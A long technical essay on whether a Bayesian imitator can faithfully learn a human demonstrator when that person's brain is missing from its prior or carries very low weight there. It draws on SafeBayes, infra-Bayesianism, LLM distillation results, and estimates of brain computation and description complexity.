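The average also doesn't determine how the errors are distributed. An average divergence of 0.001 nats per action could come from a tiny error on every action, or it could come from one action in a thousand on which the imitator gives a probability of only 37% to the action the demonstrator would certainly take. In the realizable case, the finite total allows only a limited number of errors that large, but they can recur forever if the demonstrator isn't in the prior.

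### A good fit with bad conclusions

The bound is on log-loss, and a learner with low log-loss can still be badly wrong about other things. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) demonstrates this with linear regression, which models an output as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. The learner's prior covered models with up to 50 inputs and favoured those with fewer. All the models assumed the noise had the same variance everywhere.

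Each simulated data point had a 50% chance of being "easy", meaning that every input and the output were exactly zero. At the other points, the output was noisy and depended on four of the inputs. The best model in the set used only those four inputs, with the correct weights, and was the closest to the truth in KL divergence.

On these data, standard Bayesian inference failed to identify the right model, predicted outputs poorly and was overconfident about its accuracy. It recovered at very large sample sizes, but took longer when the largest model had 100 inputs. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise constant, so that a correct model was in the set, the same learner did very well and the additional large models did no harm.

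The easy points cause trouble, even though they lie exactly on the correct line, because averaging over many wrong models improves the log-loss. A mixture of models that agree at zero and disagree elsewhere predicts little noise at zero and more elsewhere, which no single model with constant noise can do. The mixture therefore has a better log-loss than the best model in the set, an effect Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. They think standard Bayesian inference is fine for anyone who only cares about log-loss.

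If the mixture's excess log-loss is small, its action probabilities stay close to the demonstrator's, so an imitator that samples its actions from the mixture is mostly unaffected by the demonstrator's absence from the prior. The absence would matter more if we wanted to learn something else from the posterior, such as which hypothesis best explains the person.

Their repair makes the learner update more slowly, by raising the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data to a power $\eta$, the *learning rate*:

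$$w_\eta(\nu\mid a_{1:n})\;\propto\;w(\nu)\,\nu(a_{1:n})^{\eta}.$$

With $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta=0$ the learner learns nothing. The right value depends on the unknown truth. Choosing it by the usual Bayesian method tends to give values near 1, which doesn't solve the problem.

Their algorithm, SafeBayes, tries values of $\eta$ from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and computes, at each point, the expected log-loss of predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then chooses the $\eta$ with the smallest total. If the posterior is spread over hypotheses that disagree, a random draw will often predict badly even when the average predicts well. The algorithm therefore selects against the kind of averaging that caused the failure.

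In the simulations, SafeBayes did nearly as well as standard Bayes when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose a nasty example and that further study is needed to determine whether real data cause similar failures.

A lower learning rate also can't add a missing hypothesis to the prior. If the true hypothesis is in the prior but has a very low weight, a lower rate makes it slower to overcome that disadvantage. At $\eta=0.4$, it needs two and a half times as much evidence as at $\eta=1$.

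### Why a learner can't contain hypotheses costlier than itself

Kosoy expects misspecification mainly because of limits on computation. A learner that predicts with a mixture has to evaluate its hypotheses, so it needs at least as much computation as they do. If it has a trillion operations for each prediction, it can't use a hypothesis that needs two trillion. On AXRP, she said that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because they assign all their probability to hypotheses they have enough computation to run.

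She also gave a version of the argument based on self-reference, in which nobody can reliably tell you what you will do if you might hear the prediction and do the opposite. To make this precise for an imitator, suppose the demonstrator can work out the imitator's prediction and always gives whichever answer the imitator considers less likely. The mixture gives each of the demonstrator's answers a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives a run of $n$ answers at most $2^{-n}$. If the demonstrator were in the prior with weight $w$, the mixture would have to give that run a probability of at least $w$. This is impossible once $n$ exceeds $\log_2(1/w)$, so the demonstrator can't be in the prior, even though working out the demonstrator's answers takes hardly more computation than working out the imitator's prediction.

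*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids the problem in theory by using *reflective oracles*, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. These oracles let a learner's prior include other learners of the same kind, but they can't be built in practice.

Human demonstrators would rarely compute an imitator's predictions in order to defy them, so for them the limit on computation matters more than the argument from self-reference. Whether a brain exceeds that limit is an empirical question.

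A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questioned whether the limit on computation matters for learning. Suppose a learner has to identify a function that assigns a number to every graph (a set of points with lines between some of them). Its only two hypotheses are that the number is the size of the largest *clique*, a group of points that are all connected to each other, or that it is the size of the largest *independent set*, a group of points with no connections among them. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either number for large graphs.

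But the learner can choose which graphs to ask about. It asks for the function's value on a graph in which every pair of the $n$ points is connected. If the answer is $n$, the function measures cliques, and if the answer is 1, it measures independent sets. The learner has found the true hypothesis without running a long computation. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning should depend on the complexity of the whole set of hypotheses, not on how much computation each one requires.

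The reply in the discussion accepted the example but considered it mostly irrelevant. Outside contrived cases, a set of hypotheses is rarely feasible to learn when some of its members are infeasible to evaluate. We would need a set that we could specify without already knowing nearly everything, that a learner could feasibly learn, and that contained an exact description of the universe. The reply called such a set extremely implausible.

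That reply is less decisive for imitation, which needs an exact description of only one person. But the example has another weakness as a model of imitation, because a learner that knows the function measures cliques still can't predict its value for a large, tangled graph. An imitator has to produce the demonstrator's next action, and knowing her rule doesn't help if the imitator lacks the compute to work out what the rule implies.

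### The infra-Bayesian answer

Infra-Bayesianism deals with misspecification by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that the set contains every average of its members. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero and the others can be anything, even uncomputable. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which every second bit is zero.

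If an ordinary Bayesian puts a prior over the members of that set, averaging them gives a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about bits nobody knows how to predict. An infra-Bayesian learner keeps the whole set and judges each policy by its expected result under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy. It also has a prior over many such sets, so it can learn which regularities hold.

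*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the decision rule with a bet. Each of two questions is equally likely to have the answer yes or no. A powerful predictor called Omega picks one of the questions. The player can either answer it, winning \$1.10 if right and losing \$1 if wrong, or refuse to bet.

A Bayesian player who thinks his own answer can't affect the truth expects a profit of five cents per bet. But Omega can foresee his answers and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. If his two answers are independent, he is right on both only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per bet. The infra-Bayesian player's set includes the possibility that Omega selects questions this way. Her worst case is a loss if she bets and zero if she refuses, so she refuses.

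The formal guarantee concerns *regret*, the amount by which a learner's worst-case loss under a hypothesis exceeds the smallest worst-case loss any policy could achieve. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains that Kosoy proved a learner with a long enough life can bring its average regret close to zero on every hypothesis in certain broad classes. These hypotheses have finitely many states, and the learner can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is irreversible. If the real world obeys one of these hypotheses, the learner's loss is eventually about as low as the best worst-case plan could guarantee, no matter how complicated the parts of the world that the hypothesis doesn't describe are.

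The post judges the general guarantees that follow to be "pretty weak", mainly because a learner measured against the worst case can act foolishly whenever things go better than that. Suppose it has learned that a hot stove burns, and then has some good luck that none of its hypotheses explain, such as good weather. Its total loss is now so far below the worst case that the guarantee no longer prevents it from touching the stove. A commenter argued that natural algorithms would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile, which is ordinary exploration. The original poster still thought it strange that good weather could remove a guarantee about stoves.

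Ordinary Bayesian learners can also do better outside their prior than the bit example suggests. The post cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a sequence whose even bits follow a simple fixed rule and whose odd bits are arbitrary, possibly uncomputable. A learner with Solomonoff's prior learns to predict the even bits correctly, even though no hypothesis in its prior describes the whole sequence. The post describes it as an open question whether this also holds when the even bits are random with a fixed bias.

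The infra-Bayesian approach would let an imitator use hypotheses such as "she never cancels a booking", which leave the rest of the person's behaviour unspecified. A brain that takes too much compute to simulate could still obey many rules of this kind. Using them would limit the imitator's loss, but would not ensure that it resembles the person. Suppose the hypothesis is that her probability of saying yes is always between 0.3 and 0.45. Predicting 0.45 minimizes the worst-case expected log-loss, keeping it to at most 0.993 bits per answer however her probability varies within that range. But if her true probability is always 0.3, the imitator will say yes 1.5 times as often as she does. A prior with narrower ranges could reduce this error, but exact imitation would need a hypothesis that specifies her probabilities exactly.

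### Non-realizable experts in language-model training

Developers already train small language models (students) to imitate larger ones (experts) that the students may not be able to match exactly. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. In offline imitation, the student trains on a fixed collection of the expert's responses. In online imitation, the student writes its own responses, and the expert supplies the probability that it would have written them. The common online method minimises the reverse divergence, $D(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{expert})$.

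The researchers first made sure that the student could represent the expert. They took a base model, improved it with reinforcement learning, and used the result as the expert for a fresh copy of the same base model, so some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. They did this for an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown and two collections of mathematics problems. In every case the offline student matched the expert, and online imitation brought no further gain in accuracy or training speed.

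They then trained students offline on responses from other sources. For Countdown, the responses were correct solutions to the puzzles. For one mathematics collection, they came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much stronger model that solves over 95% of those problems. These students fell well short of their experts. The mathematics student's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by more than two points after training on the stronger model's solutions, compared with at most half a point when the expert was realizable.

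These experiments don't fully isolate the effect of realizability. The realizable expert and the student came from the same base model, which may make imitation easier for reasons unrelated to realizability.

The paper's theory gives one reason why realizability itself should matter. Suppose an expert nearly always solves a problem by a method the student can't carry out, and uses a method within the student's reach only once in 100 demonstrations. An offline student learns something useful only from the rare demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any offline learner there are problems on which its shortfall from perfect performance is at least on the order of

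$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{C\log|\Pi|}{N}\right\},$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student can represent, and $C$ is the largest ratio between the best student policy's probability for a response and the expert's. In the example, $C$ is 100. If the student can represent an expert who performs perfectly, $C$ is 1. This difficulty arises even when each task is a single decision, so it doesn't depend on small errors accumulating over a long run.

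Online imitation can avoid the problem, because the student asks about responses it can produce. It works well if the expert's preferences agree with the real goal, or differ from it only in ways the student can't copy. In a test of this, a 1.5-billion-parameter student was trained online with two 7-billion-parameter experts. The student's average score on two AIME mathematics competitions rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one expert, but only to 27.1% with the other.

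They also found that an imitation can perform almost as well as its expert while behaving quite differently. They compared 840 responses from the large model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with 840 from an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its responses. The models' accuracy differed by 5.46 percentage points. The total variation between their response lengths alone was about 30%, so the total variation between their complete responses must be at least as large.

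This is encouraging for someone who only wants correct answers to mathematics problems, but less so for someone who wants to imitate a trusted person because of what that person wouldn't do. A student can score well on a task and still differ from its expert in ways the score doesn't measure. The online remedy is also harder to apply to a human demonstrator, because a person can't report the probability that they would have given a particular response, while that probability can be computed for a language model.

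## Could a human brain be in the prior, and how many bits would it take?

A bounded simplicity prior excludes a model of a human demonstrator's brain if the model takes too much computation to run. Otherwise, the model's weight depends mainly on how many bits it takes to specify her particular brain. Describing only her behaviour in the training data could take far fewer bits, and a hypothesis that looks nothing like a brain might then predict her just as well.

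A program's length doesn't determine how long it takes to run. A very short program can run for a billion years, and a computer can look up an entry in an enormous table almost instantly. Length and running time are easy to confuse here because a brain seems large in every respect.

### How much computation would a brain model take?

One way to estimate the computation is to count signals. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron signals to another. A human brain has between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer takes between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal, the whole brain takes

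$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15})\times(0.1\text{ to }2)\times(1\text{ to }100)\;\approx\;10^{13}\text{ to }2\times10^{17}$$

operations per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found a range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ plausible. He thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$.

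Carlsmith estimated what it would take to perform tasks as well as a brain. Imitating one particular person, including her mistakes, might take more detail. But his figures describe what would be enough, and a more efficient program might need less. He also assumed that the computer has enough memory.

Counting neurons gives similar totals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons. One of the simplest models of a spiking neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, so 86 billion of them take about $3\times10^{14}$ to $3\times10^{15}$ operations per second, not counting synapses. A model that tracks the ion channels in each cell's membrane can take over 1,000 operations per millisecond, which raises the total to about $10^{17}$. Nobody knows how much detail a faithful model needs, and if it needed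 individual molecules, even one neuron would be infeasible to simulate.

Researchers have already run networks of roughly this size. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one project in which a cluster of 14,012 graphics chips simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The designers took the density of neurons and the rough pattern of connections from brain scans, so the network had the scale of a human brain but not the wiring of any particular one. Memory and the links between chips now limit such simulations more than processing speed does.

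Carlsmith's work fed into a well-known forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumed that a transformative system would run on about $10^{16}$ operations per second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. To get from there to a number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns, she assumed about 30 operations per parameter per second. That gave

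$$\frac{10^{16}}{30}\approx 3\times10^{14}\text{ parameters},$$

which is close to the number of synapses. She estimated that training such a network would take somewhere between $10^{31}$ and $10^{38}$ operations, depending on how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped.

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks much too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the error mainly to her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's model against newer data. Effective computation, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms, had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson expected.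 With the newer figures, Davidson's model gives 2030. These corrections concern how quickly AI developers gain computing power, so they don't change the estimate of how much a brain uses.

A hard limit on speed probably wouldn't exclude a brain from the prior of a very large learner. Even in 2020, as Carlsmith noted, a chip costing about \$10,000 could do $10^{14}$ operations a second and the Fugaku supercomputer could do $4\times10^{17}$. But a learner with only enough computing power to run one brain model couldn't compare it with a thousand others.

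### How many bits would specify one brain?

The available figures for description complexity differ by a factor of several million, because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Multiplication | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of the synapses in the neocortex, as a plain list | $1.64\times10^{14}$ synapses × 34 bits | $5.6\times10^{15}$ |
| Strengths of the same synapses | $1.64\times10^{14}$ synapses × 4.7 bits | $7.7\times10^{14}$ |
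| Fifty years of behaviour | $1.05\times10^{9}$ waking seconds × 10 bits | $10^{10}$ |
| Human genome | $3\times10^{9}$ base pairs × 2 bits | $6\times10^{9}$ |
| Long-term memory | Landauer's estimates, by several methods | about $10^{9}$ |

The most direct way to specify a brain is to list its synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a count of 164 trillion (±17%) for the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

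The figure of 4.7 bits per synapse comes from a 2015 study by Thomas Bartol and colleagues. They examined pairs of synapses in a rat's hippocampus where the same incoming fibre met the same branch of the receiving neuron. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so they ought to be equally strong, and any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets them. The differences were small enough to allow about 26 distinguishable sizes, or $\log_2 26\approx4.7$ bits. In 2024, Samavat and colleagues used a different statistical method and got 24 sizes and 4.1 to 4.6 bits. Size is a reasonable substitute for strength, since experiments in mouse cortex have found that size reliably predicts strength.

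A description of the brain must also specify which neurons each synapse connects. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so naming the target of one synapse takes $\log_2(1.6\times10^{10})\approx34$ bits, seven times as many as its strength. A plain list of targets uses more bits than necessary. If every target lay among the nearest million neurons, 20 bits would be enough to name it. These counts leave out the rest of the brain, and chemical signals and non-neuronal cells that may matter. They may also include unnecessary detail, if many synapses could change without affecting what the person does.

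Researchers have mapped the fruit fly's wiring diagram, or *connectome*, which has about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Listing the synapses, at 17 bits for each target and the same 4.7 bits for each strength, takes about 1.1 billion bits, or 140 megabytes. Models built on the connectome have predicted how the fly's neurons respond during feeding and grooming, but the connectome doesn't directly show how strongly one neuron affects another in a living fly.

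The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Software found 150 million synapses in it, though reviewers had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells. If the whole brain were equally dense, it would have about $2\times10^{14}$ synapses, which agrees with the other estimates. Imaging a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or around $2\times10^{22}$ bits. That is over 20 million times as many bits as the estimate for synapse strengths. The images take up so much more because they record what the tissue looks like at every point, so the size of a brain scan is a poor guide to the brain's description complexity.

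The genome is at the other extreme. Each base pair has one of four values, or two bits, and Cotra gives the total as 750 megabytes. That is over 100,000 times too small to list the strengths of a person's synapses, so the genome must work as a set of instructions for growing them. Much of it has nothing to do with the brain. It also omits everything a person has learned and every accident of development, so it wouldn't be enough to pick out one travel agent. Even genetically identical fruit flies differ in whether they tend to turn left or right, and they keep their preferences for days.

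In 1986, Thomas Landauer estimated the learned part at around a billion bits. He based this on measured rates at which people take in and forget information, and on how much they must know to perform as they do. He speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than its contents require. His figure covers what people demonstrably remember, so it leaves out inborn abilities and probably much of a person's temperament.

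If a genome and a billion bits of memory were enough to specify a person, the description would take about $7\times10^9$ bits. A list of synapse strengths would take a hundred thousand times as many, and nobody has shown where between the two the true figure lies. The low figure also assumes that something can turn those bits into a working brain, which would take a lot of computation.

The choice of prior also matters, because Kosoy's soft bound penalises memory far more heavily than circuit size. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, a circuit with $10^{15}$ components adds only about 50 bits to the penalty. But people learn as they work, so a faithful model would have to track every synapse that might change. If that meant all the synapses in the neocortex, memory would add at least $7.7\times10^{14}$ bits, however short the program was.

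### How much of the brain shows in behaviour?

An imitator sees only what a person does, not their synapses, and people produce information very slowly. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister of many human activities, including typing, movement, perception and memory. The survey found a typical rate of around ten bits per second.

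This rate measures how quickly a person determines the outcome of a task. For typing, it depends on how many characters she types per second and how unpredictable they are. Her choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard she presses it and whether she blinks between keystrokes do not.

A record of a person's choices at ten bits per second, 16 waking hours a day for fifty years, would contain about $10^{10}$ bits. Even if every bit were informative, that would be too few to determine the $7.7\times10^{14}$ bits of synapse strengths. Collecting that many bits at the same rate would take 2.4 million years of uninterrupted observation. A video of the person's face and hands would contain more information, but an imitator that learns from text wouldn't receive it.

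The $10^{10}$ bits are the size of the record, not the description complexity of a rule that predicts it. A program could store all fifty years and still not help predict the next day. Part of the record may also be pure chance, and a good rule should assign probabilities to that part instead of storing it. The complexity of a rule that predicts the person well could therefore be much less than $10^{10}$ bits.

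Zanichelli and colleagues use a diary to explain the difference between imitating a person's output and reproducing her brain. A language model trained on the diary could learn to write in its author's style and express her views, but the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of her brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas a true emulation would recall the memory or report that there wasn't one.

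For an imitator of the travel agent, this may not matter as long as the questions are about restaurants, because a hypothesis quite unlike her brain could predict those answers equally well. But if a client asks about her childhood, a hypothesis needs some of the bits that her restaurant choices never revealed. The description complexity of the demonstrator thus depends on the range of situations we want the imitator to handle. Covering every possible situation could take almost as many bits as describing the brain itself, but not many more, because a model of the brain would cover them all.

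### Parameters, synapses and noise

People usually judge whether a neural network is big enough to contain a brain by comparing its number of parameters with the brain's number of synapses. Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is 1/300 of Cotra's central figure for a transformative system and about 1/160 of the number of synapses in the neocortex. At 16 bits per parameter, it could store $1.6\times10^{13}$ bits, roughly 1/50 of the estimate for neocortical synapse strengths. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't generally publish the sizes of their largest models, so we can't make the same comparison for frontier systems.

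Kosoy thought Cotra's report was a relevant point of reference, but she warned that a network with as many parameters as a brain might not be able to represent one. She thought the network has to be able to represent something that approximates the brain "up to an error term that behaves like random noise".

Suppose the travel agent says yes with probability 5/6 after lunch and 1/2 before lunch, and half of her requests come after lunch, so she says yes two-thirds of the time overall. A hypothesis that always gives yes a probability of 2/3 is right on average, but its probability is too low after lunch and too high before. A hypothesis that takes account of lunch gains about 0.09 bits per answer over the simpler one, which typically multiplies the odds in its favour by about 600 over 100 answers. The simpler hypothesis isn't an adequate model of her, and this will become clear with more data.

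Now suppose that each answer depends on tiny fluctuations in her neurons that no hypothesis in the prior can predict, and that the answer is yes two-thirds of the time. The hypothesis that always gives yes a probability of 2/3 still can't predict individual answers, but its errors have no pattern that another hypothesis in the prior could use to predict better, so this learner can treat it as if it were true.

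This can mean that a brain takes far fewer bits to specify, because a model can leave out any detail whose effects look like chance. Bartol and colleagues' figure already leaves out some detail of this kind, since they count two synapses as equal when their sizes differ by less than the brain's own imprecision. A network might therefore qualify with fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, though a network with more parameters could still fail if it couldn't represent some systematic feature of the person's behaviour.

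Whether data looks random depends on how much computation the learner has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with pseudorandom number generators, which are short programs that stretch a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of bits. Without the seed, no efficient program can tell a strong generator's output from coin flips, but a learner with unlimited computation could try every seed and predict each bit. A model of a person could therefore be exact for one learner and have detectable errors for a more powerful one.

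### A short description that takes too long to run

A brain is the product of evolution, development and experience rather than a random collection of synapses, so someone who knew all of that history would need few extra bits to identify it. Finzi and colleagues define the *conditional complexity* $K(x\mid y)$ as the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when given $y$ as input. Let $x$ be the travel agent's brain at some moment and $y$ a complete physical history of the world. Picking her out of 8 billion people takes 33 bits, and picking one millisecond out of a 70-year life takes another 41. The program also needs bridge rules to find people in the physical record and read off their brains. These rules could be long, but their length has no obvious connection with the number of synapses in her brain.

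A learner doesn't have the history of the world as an input, so it would have to compute that history. The part of the program that does this might be short if physical laws and starting conditions are simple. If the laws involve chance, the program must also specify how the relevant chance events turned out, and nobody knows how many bits that would take.

The running time would be far too long in any case. Cotra's median estimate of the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago, is about $10^{41}$ operations; *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives $10^{45}$. Even for the lower figure, a machine doing $10^{15}$ operations per second would need about 3 billion billion years. That excludes the computation needed to simulate the bodies, weather and predators that shaped those brains.

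Artificial systems can have the same mismatch. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and a learning algorithm. Both are simple to describe, but the finished network is large. The shortest description of its parameters might be the rules, the algorithm and a record of any random choices. A learner using that description would have to repeat the training before it could predict AlphaZero's next move.

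Carlsmith mentions a more practical example, in which the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation whose synaptic strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so the computer regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. This worked because the anatomy came from a procedure that the computer could repeat. A real person's synapses also depend on what has happened to her, and we have no such procedure for them.

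Cotra considered a milder version of the same idea, a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Such a network would have to do millions of operations per parameter at each step, compared with between 1 and 100 for typical networks, to match her estimate of the computation a transformative system would use. She doubted that researchers could design one soon, because they would have to work out how a genome encodes a brain or invent something equally good.

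For a bounded prior, the relevant length is that of the shortest program that runs within the limit. Some of the brain's regularities may take little enough computation to use within that limit. The whole neocortex is built from a genome of a few billion bits, so there must be rules that apply to very many synapses at once. A learner that found those rules could describe the brain in fewer bits than a full list of synapses takes. It would have to store whatever it couldn't derive within the limit as if it were arbitrary.

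### Separating the brain from the world

All of these estimates assume that the imitator only has to predict a brain. Kosoy made this explicit, saying that the training has to separate the brain from the more complicated world around it.

In the formal set-up this happens automatically, because the imitator takes the observations as given. In practice the record of what the travel agent perceived may be incomplete. Suppose a client phones her to complain about a noisy restaurant, and the record leaves out the call. Her next few answers will change for a reason missing from the imitator's data. The imitator can treat the change as noise and predict less accurately, or it can try to model when clients complain, which means modelling part of the world. If the record included a recording of the call, the imitator would only have to predict how she reacts.

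Her body raises a similar problem. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a debate over how much of the body a faithful emulation would have to include. Hormones and other body chemistry constantly affect the brain, but people can lose limbs and organs and keep their personality and memories. An imitator might not need a detailed body, but it would need some way to account for an agent who is more impatient when she's hungry.

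Text from the internet fits the assumption badly. A language model learns to predict whole documents, and the next word of a football report depends on who scored in a match that the writer watched and the model had no access to. Predicting the score therefore takes more than imitating the writer's brain, and the additional part has no upper limit comparable to the number of synapses.

### What changes with millions of people?

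Most of the text that developers use for training comes from a very large number of writers. One person's brain is then only part of the target, and the description has two parts. The first contains what people have in common, such as the general design of the brain and the language they write in. The second contains what is particular to each person. In terms of conditional complexity, the total is at most roughly

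$$K(\text{shared})+\sum_i K(\text{person}_i\mid\text{shared}).$$

The shared part appears only once, so the average bits per person falls as the number of people grows, but the total still rises. A million people with Landauer's billion bits of memory each would need up to $10^{15}$ bits for the second part, more than the estimate for the strengths of one person's neocortical synapses. Knowledge that many of them have in common would move to the shared part and reduce that number.

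Data about the shared part accumulate quickly, because every writer contributes evidence. Cotra equated the 300 billion tokens of text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with about 100 billion seconds of human reading, or $10^{12}$ bits at ten bits per second. A data set a thousand times larger would contain $10^{15}$ bits, as many as it might take to specify a brain. But those bits would describe many different brains, and most writers contribute too little text to determine much about their own.

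The imitator also has to infer who is writing. This takes few bits if it already has a good model of each person. If it gives each of a million possible writers equal prior weight, then by the argument from dominance the uncertainty adds at most $\log_2 10^6\approx20$ bits of loss over the whole text. A person it has never encountered takes more bits, but it can start from what similar people do and learn only the differences. If she resembles the others, a short record of her behaviour may be enough to predict her well in ordinary situations. In unusual ones, the imitator would be relying mostly on other people's behaviour, which is a problem if we chose to imitate her because we trust her more than them.

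Having many writers also makes it harder to model brains separately from the world. When thousands of people write about the same election on the same night, their texts agree because of an event outside their brains. A collection of separate brain models would not capture that connection unless each model received the news as an input. A hypothesis that included the election result could predict the texts better, so the data favor hypotheses that model the world as well as the writers.

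## What follows if the brain is in the prior but has a very low weight?

If a model of the demonstrator's brain can run within the imitator's computing limit, the brain is in the prior and the convergence theorem applies. But a model that takes $10^{12}$ bits to specify has a prior weight of about $2^{-10^{12}}$, which has about 300 billion zeros after the decimal point. Kosoy called this situation *pseudorealizability*.

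Pseudorealizability lies between realizability and misspecification. The imitator's predictions will converge with enough data, as in any realizable case, but with the amount anyone could collect, the true hypothesis may have so little influence that the imitator predicts as if it were missing from the prior.

To see how little, let $w_t$ be the brain hypothesis's current weight, $\mu_t$ its prediction for the next action, and $\rho_t$ the weighted average prediction of all the other hypotheses. The mixture is

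$$\xi_t=w_t\,\mu_t+(1-w_t)\,\rho_t .$$

The total variation distance between $\xi_t$ and $\rho_t$ is therefore at most $w_t$. As long as the brain's weight is below one in a billion, deleting it from the prior would change each predicted probability by less than one in a billion.

Whether a prior weight is "very low" depends on the amount of data. A weight of one in a million matters a lot after five observations but may not matter after a million. Kosoy's argument includes no threshold, but we can calculate how much data it would take to overcome a given low weight.

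### How long a simpler rival stays ahead

Let $H$ be the honest-imitation hypothesis, which models the brain directly, and let $R$ be a simpler rival. Their description complexities are $L_H$ and $L_R$, so the prior odds of $H$ against $R$ are $2^{-(L_H-L_R)}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to each action. In logarithms,

$$\log_2\frac{w(H\mid a_{1:n})}{w(R\mid a_{1:n})}=-(L_H-L_R)+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{H_t(a_t)}{R_t(a_t)} .$$

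The first term on the right is the gap in the prior, in bits. Each term in the sum is the rival's log-loss on one action minus the brain hypothesis's log-loss. If $H$ is true, the expected value of that term is the KL divergence of the rival's prediction from the truth, which is never negative. With a gap of $G$ bits and an average advantage of $\delta$ bits per observation, the odds are about even after

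$$n=\frac{G}{\delta}\ \text{observations}.$$

For example, the travel agent said yes more often after lunch, and a hypothesis that accounted for this gained about 0.09 bits per answer over one that ignored it. If the lunch rule takes 30 more bits to specify, the hypothesis that includes it catches up after roughly 320 answers.

With a gap of $10^{12}$ bits and an advantage of 0.01 bits per observation, the odds are even after $10^{14}$ (100 trillion) observations. Both inputs are illustrative, though the gap lies within the very wide range of estimates for a brain's complexity. The next table shows results for other values of both inputs, assuming that the rival's own length is negligible.

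| Gap in the prior | Advantage of 0.1 bits | Advantage of 0.01 bits | Advantage of 0.001 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7\times10^{9}$ bits (genome plus long-term memory) | $7\times10^{10}$ | $7\times10^{11}$ | $7\times10^{12}$ |
| $10^{12}$ bits (illustration) | $10^{13}$ | $10^{14}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| $7.7\times10^{14}$ bits (strengths of neocortical synapses) | $7.7\times10^{15}$ | $7.7\times10^{16}$ | $7.7\times10^{17}$ |

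For comparison, DeepSeek trained both versions of its V4 language model on more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* (2026) gives 33 trillion for the larger version, V4-Pro. The illustrative example needs about three times that many observations. With the same advantage of 0.01 bits, the lowest gap in the table needs only 2% of V4-Pro's training data, and the highest needs more than 2,000 times as much. Nobody knows which gap is closest to the truth, so these figures alone don't show that current data sets are too small.

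But those tokens come from a huge number of writers, whereas the calculation is about one demonstrator. At one observation per waking second, $10^{14}$ observations would require about 95,000 fifty-year records.

The evidence in one person's record is also limited. If a rival hypothesis predicts her with a loss of ten bits per second, roughly the rate at which people produce information, its total loss over fifty years is about $10^{10}$ bits. No hypothesis can gain more than that on the rival, because loss cannot fall below zero. A lifetime's record could therefore close at most 1% of a gap of $10^{12}$ bits. To close a gap of $7\times10^9$ bits, the brain hypothesis would have to reduce the loss by nearly seven of the ten bits every second, which is impossible if more than a third of those bits are pure chance.

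The change is abrupt. In the illustrative example, after 99% of the $10^{14}$ observations, the brain hypothesis is behind by $10^{10}$ bits, so its weight is still far too small to affect any prediction. Its odds typically double every 100 observations, so near the end they go from a thousand to one against to a thousand to one in favour in about 2,000 observations.

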